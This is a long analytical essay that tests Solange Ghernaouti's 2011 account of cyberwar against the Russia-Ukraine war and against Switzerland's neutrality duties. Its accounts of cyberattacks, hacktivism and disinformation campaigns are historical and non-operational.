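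Ghernaouti's two reasons, retaliation and shared dependence, explain little at this level. She offered them only for massive cyberwar, and she expected states to use the internet to weaken each other in peacetime. Security software stopped the wiper in Poland. Hybrid CoE's *Cyber deterrence* (2021), a study of Estonia's policy since 2007, calls this kind of defence "denial" and lists it alongside punishment and entanglement, which roughly match Ghernaouti's two reasons. At the end of her article, she calls for more resilient infrastructure, but as prevention rather than deterrence.

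Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity, targets or number of parties. In 2011 Ghernaouti has no developed theory of it, but she describes several ways it could happen. States can combine cyberattacks with conventional operations, for example to blind an enemy's intelligence or block its communications. Civilians can attack government sites without orders, which makes a conflict harder for governments to stop. And because infrastructure is interconnected, the countries fighting a worldwide cyberwar could not confine it to themselves. One could add mistakes to this list. Akoto (2018) writes in a law review article on state cyberattacks that the motives behind them are often impossible to determine. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid, for example, may not know whether it has caught a spy or the first stage of an attack.

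The Polish case escalated in only one of these ways. CERT Polska calls it a significant escalation over earlier incidents and the first destructive operation publicly linked to that group. But the EU and Britain responded with accusations and sanctions, and the exchange did not turn into open war.

Her later comments add little on escalation. In the slides for an October 2023 talk, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, Ghernaouti (2023) asks whether code and information are weapons of mass destruction. She doesn't answer the question there or discuss deterrence or retaliation, so the slides are no evidence that she has changed her mind. She does stress that digital systems and the electricity supply each fail without the other. She presents this dependence only as a danger, whereas in 2011 she had treated dependence partly as a reason for restraint.

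### Active defence and cybercrime law

Ghernaouti also sees a legal obstacle to deterrence. Active defence means going beyond one's own network to stop an attack, for instance by breaking into the server that controls a botnet and shutting it down. Cybercrime laws generally forbid entering somebody else's computer without permission, with no general exception for victims. She therefore argues that these laws conflict with active defence and reprisals, which she says every military doctrine includes. In her view, deterrence in the military sense cannot work if it scrupulously respects these laws. Attackers can also operate from "digital havens", countries where cybercrime is not illegal.

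The argument is strongest for a company that wants to hit back. The company could easily damage a hospital computer that a botnet had hijacked, and a prosecutor would have good reason to object. The argument is weaker for governments, which can pass laws authorising their armed forces or intelligence services to act. But such a law does not bind the country where the targeted server is located, and officials there may still regard the operation as a crime or a breach of sovereignty.

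She added that the treaties on war do not suit cyber conflict. States have since come slightly closer to agreement. The Red Cross (ICRC) article *L’application des principes du DIH aux cyberopérations* (2025) recounts that UN talks on the subject began in 1998 on a Russian initiative, and that in 2013 a group of government experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. How it applies is still in dispute.

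### A treaty and an agency

Ghernaouti had proposed her remedy before the 2011 article. In 2009, she and the Norwegian judge Stein Schjolberg called for a global agreement on cybersecurity and cybercrime. In *We need a Cyberspace Treaty*, Ghernaouti-Hélie (2010) argued that regional and bilateral agreements would not be enough, and that the UN's International Law Commission should consider drafting a treaty that defined acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Serious crimes against peace and security committed through the internet would become crimes under international law, even where national law did not punish them. In *A Global Protocol on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* (2011), she and Schjolberg discussed giving the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over the worst cases.

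In 2010 Ghernaouti called a UN framework the best means of deterring cyber threats. By October 2011 she described the threat of "powerfully destructive" cyberattacks as a proven defence, alongside diplomacy and cooperation. She still wanted a treaty, so this was a change of emphasis rather than a reversal. But the two positions are in tension, because a state that relies on threatening such attacks has a reason to resist a treaty that bans them.

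She also wanted an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its safety work in mind rather than its better-known inspections. Writing a few months after the Fukushima disaster, she observed that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had not helped prevent it, while the agency was useful in coordinating the follow-up and working on prevention. Her cyber agency would likewise promote safe and peaceful use of the technology. States could probably agree to that more easily than to inspections, but it would not settle who checks that they keep their promises.

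Verification is the harder problem, because inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but anyone can copy a malicious program in seconds and hide it on a memory stick. Security teams also need similar programs to test their own defences. Supporters of cyber arms control reply that negotiators have overcome serious obstacles with other weapons. Negotiators could also ban certain uses, such as attacks on hospitals, instead of the programs themselves. But to enforce such a ban, they would have to establish who had broken it, and Ghernaouti's own argument about attribution would apply again.

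Powerful states could also block enforcement. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court, and each can veto action in the Security Council. The French foreign ministry accuses Russia of violating the UN's existing voluntary norms for cyberspace, which Russia had endorsed. In July 2025 the UN working group on the subject agreed to hand over to a permanent forum for discussion, which has no inspectors or powers to punish.

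The UN has gone further on crime, adopting a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. University of Navarra's *The UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty designed to combat cybercrime. States began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. It covers much of what Ghernaouti wanted for the police, including shared definitions of offences and cooperation across borders. It does not set rules for cyberwar, give the International Criminal Court a role or create the agency she proposed. Critics fear that authoritarian governments will use its powers against their own citizens. Ghernaouti called for worldwide harmonisation in her 2010 article but did not address this risk there.

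## How her account fares against the war in Ukraine

Ghernaouti seems to have said little in public about how Russia and Ukraine have fought each other online since the full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022. A 2022 interview, *Cyber-attaques en Suisse sur des particuliers?*, concerned the risk to Switzerland after the sanctions against Russia. She gave an online talk on 19 September 2022 to ARCSI, a French association of cipher and information security reservists, according to its *Lettre Lundi Cyber No51*. *Lettre Lundi Cyber No62* gives the talk's title, a question about whether cybersecurity can be effective. The slides for her October 2023 talk to the association do not mention Ukraine.

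Her 2011 article makes three general claims that can be compared with the war. She wrote that attackers could combine cyberattacks with conventional military operations, that any internet user could become a full participant in a conflict, and that information could serve as a weapon without malicious code.

Together these come close to hybrid conflict, the combined use of military force, cyberattacks, disinformation and other pressure, often short of declared war. She didn't use the term in 2011, but Dugoin-Clément's *La guerre hybride en Ukraine* (2016) applied it to the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Université Laval (2025) adds that nobody officially declares a hybrid war, which makes it harder to attribute attacks and respond to them. Since 2022 the term has suited Russia's pressure on Ukraine's allies better than the open war in Ukraine.

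### The Viasat attack

About an hour before the ground offensive began, attackers cut off thousands of modems from KA-SAT, a satellite belonging to the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian army was among its users. The attackers got in through a badly configured VPN, a gateway for remote connections, and reached the part of the network used to manage the modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed, but Viasat had to ship about 30,000 replacement modems.

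The attack on Viasat also caused damage outside Ukraine. SDQuébec's *Le conflit en Ukraine pousse l'Europe à muscler sa stratégie cyber* (2022) reports that thousands of users lost internet access in Germany, France, Hungary, Greece, Italy and Poland. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with some 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing electricity. Ghernaouti had written that it is difficult to attack over the internet without passing through infrastructure in neutral or allied countries. The Viasat attack supports her claim and goes beyond it, because customers in those six countries were using the network under attack.

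On 10 May 2022, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, attributed the attack to the Russian government, as did Britain and the United States. They took almost eleven weeks to do so, although the timing had made Russia the obvious suspect from the first morning. The delay fits her view that responsibility is hard to prove.

The military effect is harder to judge. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior official at Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, spoke of a huge loss of communications at the very beginning of the war. In September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him. He said the army relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite as a backup. The Ukrainian government had an interest in playing down the damage, and outsiders can't check either version. But Ukrainian units kept fighting around Kyiv, and Starlink terminals, which connect to another American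 company's satellites, began arriving within days.

Ghernaouti had listed deceiving the enemy, disrupting its intelligence, paralysing strategic centres and blocking communications among the aims of a combined attack. The Viasat attack shows that an invading army will try to block communications. But she wrote only that cyberattacks *can* accompany military operations, so one example is enough to prove her right. She did not estimate how much an army would gain, which governments wanted to know in 2022.

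### What the wipers achieved

Russia had used wipers, programs that erase data, in Ukraine before the invasion. Dubov (2022), in *Russia's War in Ukraine*, lists attacks on a regional energy company in 2015 and on the finance ministry and treasury in 2016, followed by NotPetya in 2017. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world.

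In January 2022 the WhisperGate wiper hit Ukrainian government computers, again with a fake ransom note. HermeticWiper struck hundreds of machines on the eve of the invasion. Thales' *2022-2023 : A year of Cyber Conflict in Ukraine* (2023) also covers IsaacWiper, CaddyWiper, DoubleZero and AcidRain, which analysts linked to the Viasat attack. So many programs in so short a time suggest a serious effort. But most of the known victims were civilian agencies and companies, which could rebuild their computers from backups. There is no good public evidence that a wiper stopped a Ukrainian military unit from fighting.

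Power stations and substations were closer to the targets Ghernaouti had in mind. In April 2022 defenders found Industroyer2, a program written to operate electrical equipment, in Ukraine's energy network. Ukraine's computer emergency team said it had stopped the attack before it caused a blackout. Guiffard (2023), in *L'Ukraine, un allié essentiel à la protection du territoire numérique américain*, notes that Industroyer2 closely resembles Pipedream, which American companies had discovered before anyone could use it against industrial plants in the United States.

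An attack on the grid succeeded six months later, on 10 October 2022, when Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group, opened circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation and cut the power. Russia fired missiles at cities and power stations across the country on the same day. Mandiant, an American security firm, investigated the attack and published its findings a year later. The attack is probably the best example of what Ghernaouti described, even if the timing was a coincidence. It also shows the limits of such attacks, because engineers can close a breaker again, while a transformer destroyed by a missile may take months to replace.

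### Two readings of the same record

By the autumn of 2022, many observers thought Russia's cyberattacks had achieved less than expected. An article on the war's first lessons in Le Rubicon, a French-language review of international security, reflected this doubt in its title, *Invisible, impotent ou immature* (2022). That December, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded that the attacks had contributed little to Russia's military effort. On this view, cyberattacks are poorly suited to a war of artillery and tanks because they take long to prepare, their results are uncertain, and an army that is free to bomb a television tower has little reason to hack it.

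Others disagreed with the sceptics and thought that a cyber offensive had taken place but failed. General Aymeric Bonnemaison, then head of French military cyberdefence, told members of parliament that there had been no "cyber Pearl Harbor" but that "la cyberguerre a bel et bien lieu" (cyberwar really is taking place), L'Usine Digitale reported. AGEAT's *L'emploi de la cyber-électronique en Ukraine* credits Ukraine's defence in depth with defeating a "cyber blitzkrieg". The Centre canadien pour la cybersécurité, a government agency, said that Ukraine had greatly improved its security since 2014, with recent help from allied governments and technology companies. Shortly before the invasion, Ukraine had also changed its law to let ministries move their data to servers abroad, out of reach of missiles.

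AGEAT also suggests that Russia may have kept part of its arsenal in reserve. It could have done so for deterrence, or because it expected Kyiv to fall within days and so needed the networks intact, but nobody outside the Russian command can say.

Weak attacks and strong defences both leave little visible damage, so the attacks that got through are the most useful evidence. In December 2023 hackers crippled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million subscribers lost service, many of them for days. Air-raid alerts failed in some places. Ukraine's security service said the intruders had been inside the network for months and had wiped thousands of virtual servers. It also said the army barely noticed, because it used other means of communication. The service has an interest in saying so, but Russia made no breakthrough during the outage. The attacker gained little on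 the battlefield even though the defence had failed, which favours weak attacks as the explanation there, at least for disruptive attacks. For civilians, strong defences are the better explanation, because without the defenders' work there would probably have been more outages like this one.

Spying may have helped the Russian army more than sabotage did. Le Rubicon suggested in 2022 that both sides might be using hacking to locate targets, and mentioned senior Russian officers whose phones may have revealed their positions, though electronic warfare could also explain their deaths. The evidence has since improved. In February 2025 Google described how Sandworm helped Russian soldiers link the Signal accounts on captured phones to its own servers so that it could keep reading the messages. In May 2025 Western agencies reported that another Russian military intelligence unit had tried to get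 into thousands of cameras, many at border crossings and railway stations, to follow aid shipments. Ghernaouti wrote in 2011 that armed forces had moved into cyberspace to spy, but she left spying out of her list of ways to support a military operation, and the war suggests it belongs near the top.

The attacks have continued. In 2025 ESET found Sandworm using new wipers against Ukrainian government bodies, energy and logistics companies, and the grain trade, a main source of the country's export income. On 15 June 2026 Ukraine joined the EU's cybersecurity reserve, which lets it call for emergency help against large-scale attacks (Baba Aissa, 2026, *L'Ukraine rejoint la réserve de cybersécurité de l'UE*). Ukraine also helps its allies by hosting French cyber soldiers, who take turns there to study Russian methods (Intelligence Online, 2026, *Le régiment de cyberdéfense français déploie ses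 spécialistes en Ukraine*), which suggests that those allies consider Russia's hackers a threat.

Ghernaouti also argued that developed states are more vulnerable because they depend more on information technology. Ukraine complicates this argument. It was highly digitised, with identity papers and public services on a phone app, but the same skills and connections helped it recover. It came to depend instead on foreign firms such as Microsoft and on Starlink, whose owner, Elon Musk, refused in 2022 to extend coverage for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea. The French researcher Julien Nocetti has since written an article on Silicon Valley and the war, presented in Politique étrangère's *3 questions à Julien Nocetti* (2026). In her 2023 slides, Ghernaouti complains of "le joug des plateformes" (the yoke of the platforms) but doesn't connect it to war, although Ukraine would have been a good example.

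### Civilians who join the fighting

Two days after the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited volunteers to join an "IT Army" on the messaging service Telegram. Its channel listed Russian websites to attack, including those of banks, companies and ministries, and pointed to tools for denial-of-service attacks. At its peak, the channel had around 300,000 subscribers. Other recruitment was less public. TechCentral's *Ukrainian hackers target Russian power grid, railways* (2022) describes a volunteer group that planned to sabotage Russian infrastructure after defence ministry officials approached a Ukrainian businessman.

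This is very close to what Ghernaouti had described eleven years earlier, and that description held up best of her three claims. She wrote that civilians could mobilise online very quickly, that propagandists could distribute instructions and tools for attacks, and that others often steer the people who flood websites. At the time, hacktivism was near its height, with the Anonymous movement in the news. It then declined for about a decade, according to Le Rubicon's *Appréhender l'hacktivisme pro-ukrainien face à l'invasion russe* (2022), because of tougher policing and the lack of a major war involving the West.

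Her view of how much such volunteers matter has held up less well. She assumed that the number of potential "cyberagents" reflects a country's strength, and so ranked China first in the world because it had 477 million internet users. She added that they would all have to be patriotic, but the war casts doubt on the assumption that numbers reflect strength. A subscriber to a channel may never attack anything, and Cambridge researchers who measured website attacks in 2022 found that the initial surge faded within weeks. Small, skilled groups did more damage. In July 2025 two of them, Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, claimed an attack on the Russian airline Aeroflot that forced it to cancel dozens of flights.

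On the Russian side, Killnet and NoName057(16) flooded the websites of governments, airports and banks in countries that supported Ukraine. Most of these attacks caused a few hours of inconvenience. Swissinfo reports that the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva documented hundreds of cyberattacks connected with the war, some against Ukraine's allies. A European police operation took down more than 100 of NoName's servers in July 2025, but the group soon resumed its attacks.

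It is often unclear whether such groups are independent. *Ukraine vs. Russland*, an essay by Helbling, Ruggli and Donon on a Swiss Armed Forces website, divides the participants into governmental, paragovernmental, criminal and decentralised organisations. Some fit more than one category. American prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that Russian military intelligence had founded and financed CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, a self-described hacktivist group that had tampered with water systems in the United States. Ghernaouti had asked in 2011 how anyone could tell such actors apart, and in this case investigators took years to do it.

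Volunteers also take a legal risk that she did not discuss. An expert in Galaxus' *Interviewing a cybersecurity expert* warned that Russia could classify foreign members of the IT Army as combatants. Their legal position is in some ways worse than a combatant's. Combatants are essentially members of the armed forces, and a state that captures them may not punish them simply for fighting. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities don't have that immunity, and they lose their protection from attack for as long as they take part. Helping to shut down an air defence network would very likely count as direct participation, but flooding a bank's website probably would not, because the harm is too slight. Either could still be a crime in the volunteer's own country, though few prosecutors have shown much interest in people who attack Russia.

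In October 2023 two legal and technical advisers at the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers, including a ban on attacking hospitals and other civilian targets. The IT Army and Killnet were unenthusiastic at first, but later told the BBC that they would try to comply. Since banks and airports are usually civilian targets, both groups would have had to stop much of what they did to comply strictly.

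### Information without malicious code

Ghernaouti dated the modern use of information as a weapon to the first Gulf War, when millions of people followed the fighting live on CNN. She argued that information "n'a même pas besoin de code malveillant" (doesn't even need malicious code) to manipulate people in support of a conflict. The French researcher Maud Quessard also starts from the Gulf War in Polytechnique Insights' *A collective digital umbrella to guarantee digital sovereignty*.

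A Russian campaign known as Doppelganger is a good test of her account because investigators have documented it unusually well. From the spring of 2022, its operators copied the websites of newspapers such as Der Spiegel, Le Monde and The Guardian. They registered web addresses that differed from the real ones by a few letters, filled the copies with invented articles, and spread the links through advertisements and fake accounts. None of this required breaking into a newspaper's computers. The operators typically used the articles to tell Europeans that sanctions were ruining them or that Ukraine was corrupt and losing.

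The research groups EU DisinfoLab and Qurium exposed the campaign in September 2022. Meta, the owner of Facebook, traced it to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, and the EU sanctioned both in 2023. In September 2024 the United States seized 32 of the campaign's web addresses and accused the Russian presidential administration of directing it. The method has continued despite these measures. Euronews' *L'Ukraine alerte sur de faux sites officiels et médias* (2026) reports a Ukrainian warning about fake government and media websites linked to Russian intelligence.

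So Ghernaouti was right that such an operation needs no malicious code, but it is less clear whether it works. Thomas Rid, who had argued that cyberwar would not take place, studied documents leaked from the Social Design Agency. He concluded that its staff exaggerated their success to the people funding them and that anxious Western coverage had given them their biggest boost. European governments kept renewing their sanctions throughout. A campaign can still reinforce existing doubts, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. But her claim is too broad to settle the question, because she groups CNN's war coverage and WikiLeaks with deliberate manipulation, so almost any news that influences opinion during a war would count as a weapon.

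Ghernaouti's later remarks on faked images are brief. In the October 2023 slides, she places "Deep Fake" beside "culture du faux" (a culture of fakery) and asks how people can tell true from false. On another slide she asks whether to speak of influence or of information war. She answers neither question there and gives no example from Ukraine, not even the famous one from 16 March 2022. That day hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran a false message of surrender from President Zelensky, while a deepfake video of him telling soldiers to lay down their arms circulated online. The face was unconvincing, the government had warned of such a trick two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly replied with his own video. The hackers needed a cyberattack to reach the channel's viewers, which fits Dubov's observation that Russia treats hacking and psychological operations as parts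 of one "information warfare".

On 25 February 2022, amid rumours that he had fled, Zelensky filmed himself and his closest colleagues on a phone in central Kyiv and said they were all still there. This true message was probably the most effective use of information in the war's first days. Ghernaouti had written that a government at war must control its image and mobilise public opinion, and that victory depends "en partie" (partly) on mastering information.

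## What cyber conflict means for neutral Switzerland

In 2011, Ghernaouti remarked that online attacks can hardly avoid neutral or allied countries. She didn't mention Switzerland, but the problem applies to it. A neutral state must keep countries at war from using its territory, and hostile data can pass through Switzerland or start there without the Swiss authorities noticing.

### What the law requires of a neutral state

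The law of neutrality sets out a neutral state's duties in wars between other states. Most of these duties go back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. Neutrality policy is whatever the state does beyond them to convince others that it will stay neutral. Dahinden (2021), a former Swiss ambassador to the United States, distinguishes between the two in *La neutralité de la Suisse à l'ère de la cyberguerre*. According to his list of duties, which follows the foreign ministry's official account, a neutral state must stay out of the fighting, be able to defend itself, treat both sides alike when it exports arms, send neither side troops or mercenaries, and deny both the use of its territory. In return, the countries at war must leave that territory alone.

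Ghernaouti's remark relates to the duty concerning territory. The diplomats of 1907, who were thinking of telegraphs and radio, banned military radio stations on neutral soil but did not require a neutral state to stop armies from sending messages over ordinary cables and transmitters. Dahinden infers that Switzerland probably must not let other states wage cyberwar from its servers and networks, though it needn't block every use of them.

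On this analogy, Switzerland's duties depend on whether an attack crosses its territory or starts there. Data passing through to a third country resembles a telegram on a public cable. A server in Zurich from which an army directs an attack is more like the military radio station, and the authorities would have to act against it. The telegram comparison is open to challenge, because malicious code can itself be the weapon, and the same convention forbids armies to move munitions across neutral territory.

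Dahinden also reads the duty of self-defence as a duty to protect computer networks well enough that the countries at war cannot use them. A state that took no reasonable precautions would fail in this duty, but he leaves open what counts as reasonable. He is also undecided about offensive capabilities, because a neutral state might be expected to show restraint, yet it can hardly build good defences without knowing how to attack, and it may have to defend itself one day. Since 2017, Swiss law has allowed the Federal Intelligence Service to break into computers abroad to disrupt an attack on Swiss critical infrastructure, if the government agrees. This is a limited form of the active defence that Ghernaouti said cybercrime laws obstruct.

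The remaining duties are also harder to apply online. Much cyberwar technology has civilian uses, so it is difficult to treat both sides alike in exports. A Swiss security company that works for a foreign army may resemble a supplier of mercenaries. Dahinden also asks when help for a country under cyberattack stops being humanitarian and becomes support for one side. For instance, engineers who restore a hospital's network might then be asked to repair the army's network.

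The Swiss government told the UN in 2021 that the law of neutrality applies in cyberspace during wars between states. The Swiss intelligence service's annual report, *La sécurité de la Suisse 2026* (SRC, 2026), says that Switzerland also applies the UN's eleven norms of responsible behaviour, which include preventing the misuse of computers on its territory. These norms are voluntary, but they also apply in peacetime. They would cover Chinese spying on a European ministry through a Swiss server, whereas the law of neutrality would not, because China and that country are not at war.

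Under the UN wording, states should not "knowingly" allow such misuse. This is fair to a government that cannot see the traffic, but it also excuses one that chooses not to monitor it. Dahinden's reading of self-defence limits that excuse, because it requires a neutral state to take precautions before anyone complains.

### Attacks through Swiss servers

Attackers often choose Switzerland deliberately. Traffic from a server in the same region as the target attracts less attention. According to the SRC, Chinese and Russian state hackers are the main users of rented Swiss servers for spying on military and political targets in other countries. State hackers have sometimes also used such servers for sabotage abroad.

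Attackers usually rent servers through a "bulletproof" hosting provider, a company that shields its customers from investigators. This provider may rent the servers from a Swiss data centre, which then deals only with a reseller and may never learn who uses them. Many of these resellers have offshore shell companies and accept cryptocurrency. Swiss law requires resellers that use Swiss data centres to disclose information about their customers, but they generally don't. Attackers also constantly replace parts of their networks, sometimes within hours, so a server may be out of use before investigators reach it.

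Besides renting equipment, attackers hijack it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, or BACS in German) is the federal office that collects reports of cyberattacks. According to its report on late 2025, BACS (2026), attackers relay attacks through networks of hijacked routers and other connected devices, many of which belonged to Swiss households and organisations. Criminals use these networks, and states use them for espionage and sabotage. Somebody who never updates their home router can therefore help a foreign intelligence service without knowing it.

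This evidence supports Ghernaouti's remark and makes it more serious, because a government can do more about a server on its soil than about data in transit. The Swiss authorities do look for such activity. In 2025 the SRC received permission for 209 surveillance measures, 112 of them related to attacks on critical infrastructure, although each three-month extension counts as a new measure. The SRC also had four mandates under way to search cross-border cable traffic. The state would probably have to monitor more of innocent people's traffic to detect much more.

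### The warnings of 2022

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia on 28 February 2022. Dahinden had written a year earlier that sanctions rarely concern the law of neutrality but can damage a neutral state's credibility. The Swiss government said the country was still neutral. Russia disagreed, and that August it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

Ghernaouti spoke about the risk at least twice. Avis d'experts, a catalogue of academics' media appearances, lists an item with her on 6 March 2022 under the English title "Cyberwar, a threat to Switzerland". The entry has no summary, and the title alone doesn't show what she predicted.

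The other is the interview *Cyber-attaques en Suisse sur des particuliers?*, which apparently appeared on the news site Watson. According to its introduction, Switzerland must expect cyberattacks after the sanctions. The headline is a question about whether private individuals could be attacked, followed by a quotation in answer, "On ne peut rien exclure" (nothing can be excluded). So the interview presents attacks on the country as expected and attacks on individuals only as possible. But the firmer statement is in the editors' words, and neither line gives a likely date, method or amount of damage.

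The official warnings were similar. On 25 February, before the sanctions, the NCSC (2022) had seen no increase in attacks on Switzerland, though it thought side effects of the war were possible. After the sanctions, it expected attackers to single out Swiss authorities and financial institutions, according to *Cyber attacks expected in Switzerland after adopting EU sanctions against Russia*, by the security company Dreamlab Technologies.

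Little happened at first. In May 2022 the telecoms operator Swisscom reported in its *Cyber Security Threat Radar 2021/2022* (2022) that it had not seen more attacks on Swiss network infrastructure. Criminals were exploiting the war by sending private individuals phishing messages and fake appeals for donations, but this was fraud rather than Russian retaliation.

### Disruption without lasting damage

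The expected attacks on Swiss institutions came in June 2023, more than fifteen months after the sanctions. NoName057(16), the pro-Russian hacktivist group, carried out two waves of denial-of-service attacks in the first two weeks of the month. The NCSC linked the first to the War Material Act, which governs Swiss arms exports, and the second to the announcement that President Zelensky would address the Swiss parliament by video. The second wave hit the websites of parliament, several federal offices, large companies, airports, cities, cantons and the Swiss Bankers Association.

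The group attacked the application layer. Attackers who use this method send requests that look like ordinary visits but require a lot of processing, such as searches of a large site. These requests can overload a website with far less traffic than a crude flood, and they are harder to filter out without also blocking real visitors.

NCSC's *Analyse en aval d'un cyberincident* (2023) found no lasting damage and judged that most targets had been well prepared. An overloaded website works again once the traffic stops or is filtered out, and its data is normally untouched.

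Criminals did more lasting harm that month by leaking data, which restarting a server can't undo. The ransomware group Play had stolen files from Xplain, which supplies software to Swiss police forces and federal authorities, and published them online in mid-June. The federal administration later found about 65,000 of its own documents among them.

The Ukraine peace conference at the Bürgenstock resort, on 15 and 16 June 2024, was an obvious target. Five days earlier, President Viola Amherd said that cyberattacks on Switzerland were increasing but gave no details, according to The Swiss Times' *Amherd* (2024). On the Sunday morning of the conference, a power cut in Bern forced some federal offices onto emergency electricity, and rumours of a cyberattack spread. The NCSC ruled out a cyberattack after checking with the grid operators and power companies, according to its first review of the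 conference. Someone did vandalise a public web portal run by a Swiss association, which briefly affected a system used by response teams, but the operators quickly removed the false data.

The federal half-yearly report for the period covers attacks around two events, presumably including the conference. The attacks caused minor disruption and never seriously threatened the events' systems or data. The rumour in Bern also caused some alarm, and spread because people had been told to expect an attack.

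Denial-of-service attacks continued in 2025, when pro-Palestinian groups were also active, according to the NCSC's report on the first half of that year. Since April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours, which gives a better picture than press coverage does. The NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2025/2* (2026) lists 145 such reports for the second half of 2025. The number rose to 200 in the first half of 2026, perhaps partly because more operators were complying with the new duty. ICTjournal's *Les cybermenaces continuent de peser sur la Suisse* (2026) classifies 12.7% of the 200 as denial-of-service attacks, or about 25 cases, and 26% as hacking. The public sector was the most frequent victim, with 19.4%. These categories do not show how many attacks were political.

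NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026) says that nobody has yet carried out a targeted cybersabotage attack on Swiss critical infrastructure, but warns that the risk could change with the geopolitical situation. It uses an incident in Poland as a case study. Swisscom (2026) calls the situation far worse than in 2025. Its view deserves attention because it runs much of the country's network, but it also sells security services.

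### Can such a warning be wrong?

The firmer warning in the 2022 interview came true, at least in a weak sense. Attackers targeted Switzerland after the sanctions, but the NCSC linked the June 2023 attacks to later decisions about weapons and Zelensky. The official warning was more precise, and the June attacks did hit federal authorities and the bankers' association.

"Nothing can be excluded", by contrast, deserves no credit as a forecast, because no event could prove it wrong. Hackers didn't empty thousands of Swiss bank accounts, but the statement would have been true either way.

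One can reply that a warning may look exaggerated because it led people to prepare. The June 2023 attacks partly support this, since most targets were ready and suffered little. But there is no evidence that Ghernaouti's interviews made them ready, and banks and federal offices also had official advice. A warning is also more useful if people know how to act on it. A household can update its router and ignore fake appeals for donations, while a bank needs a way to filter traffic.

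The SRC shows that a warning can prompt preparation and still be checked against events. It ties its words for probability to a percentage scale and calls further denial-of-service attacks on Swiss targets very likely, especially around international conferences and the World Economic Forum in Davos. If several years passed without such attacks, one could say the service had been wrong. It considers attacks on industrial control systems less likely in Switzerland than in EU and NATO countries that give Ukraine military support.

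In fairness, Ghernaouti was answering a journalist's question about private individuals, and claiming certainty would have been worse. Headline writers also tend to pick the most alarming words in an interview.

### Preparedness and dependence

Under the test Ghernaouti set out in 2011, a country is ready for massive cyberattacks only if it has strategic alliances and a powerful offensive force. Switzerland cannot fully meet this test because a neutral state may not join a defensive alliance. It can exchange information and train with others, and it has participated in the NATO-accredited cyberdefence centre in Tallinn since 2019, but none of these partners has promised to retaliate on its behalf. Ghernaouti does not discuss what her test would mean for a neutral country.

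Ghernaouti's test of offensive force and alliances was meant for massive attacks, which Switzerland has not yet faced. The argument that ends her article suits the country better. No white paper or military doctrine, she writes, can make up for a lack of responsibility in civil society or of effective partnerships between companies and the state. The Swiss experience so far supports this. The targets' preparation limited the damage in June 2023, and the networks that attackers use consist partly of devices whose owners neglect them.

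In *Au-delà de la cybersécurité des défis civilisationnels*, Ghernaouti (2021) complains that society organises itself around digital technology without questioning the dependencies and vulnerabilities this creates. Her October 2023 slides list sovereignty, metals, manufacturing and supply chains among the geopolitical questions that digital technology raises. Both passages concern the environmental and social harms of technology, and she does not apply them to attacks by states.

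Solar installations in Switzerland usually stay connected to their manufacturers' servers. ICTjournal's *Le cloud des fabricants, maillon faible du photovoltaïque suisse* (2026) reports a warning from Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity that hackers who broke into a manufacturer's servers could switch off installations remotely, and that a manufacturer could be forced to do the same. The institute considers this a serious risk because solar power now matters to the country's electricity supply. Protecting every server in Switzerland would not remove the risk, because the manufacturer's servers may be abroad. The government published a report on the country's digital sovereignty, Conseil fédéral's *Souveraineté numérique de la Suisse* (2025), in response to a parliamentary request from December 2022.

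### How much protection neutrality gives

The SRC's assessment suggests that staying out of the war has some benefit, since pro-Russian groups prioritise attacks on countries that arm Ukraine. But the benefit is limited because Switzerland's electricity grid is closely tied to its neighbours' grids. Swissinfo reported after the SRC's 2025 assessment that a state might attack Swiss infrastructure to harm other countries that rely on it. Neutrality would not deter an attacker with this aim. The 2026 report adds that Swiss targets become more attractive as EU and NATO countries protect theirs better, unless Switzerland does the same.

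The Swiss disagree about how strict their neutrality should be. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s security situation has deteriorated significantly*, a government report in May 2026 found that Switzerland was increasingly expected to contribute more to Europe's security. Two months earlier, in Le Temps' *La neutralité de la Suisse reste utile à la Russie*, the historian Jean-François Fayet argued that Russia still found Swiss neutrality useful. Russia also seemed to be softening its tone towards Switzerland.

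Supporters of a stricter neutrality submitted a popular initiative in April 2024 to write it into the constitution. Their text barred non-military sanctions against countries at war, apart from those the UN requires, so it would have ruled out adopting the EU's sanctions in 2022. It also banned membership of defensive alliances but allowed cooperation with one if Switzerland faced a military attack or preparations for one. The text did not specify how this exception would apply to cyberattacks. For example, if the authorities found a foreign army's software hidden in the Swiss power grid, they would have to decide whether it was meant for spying or an attack before they knew how far they could work with NATO.
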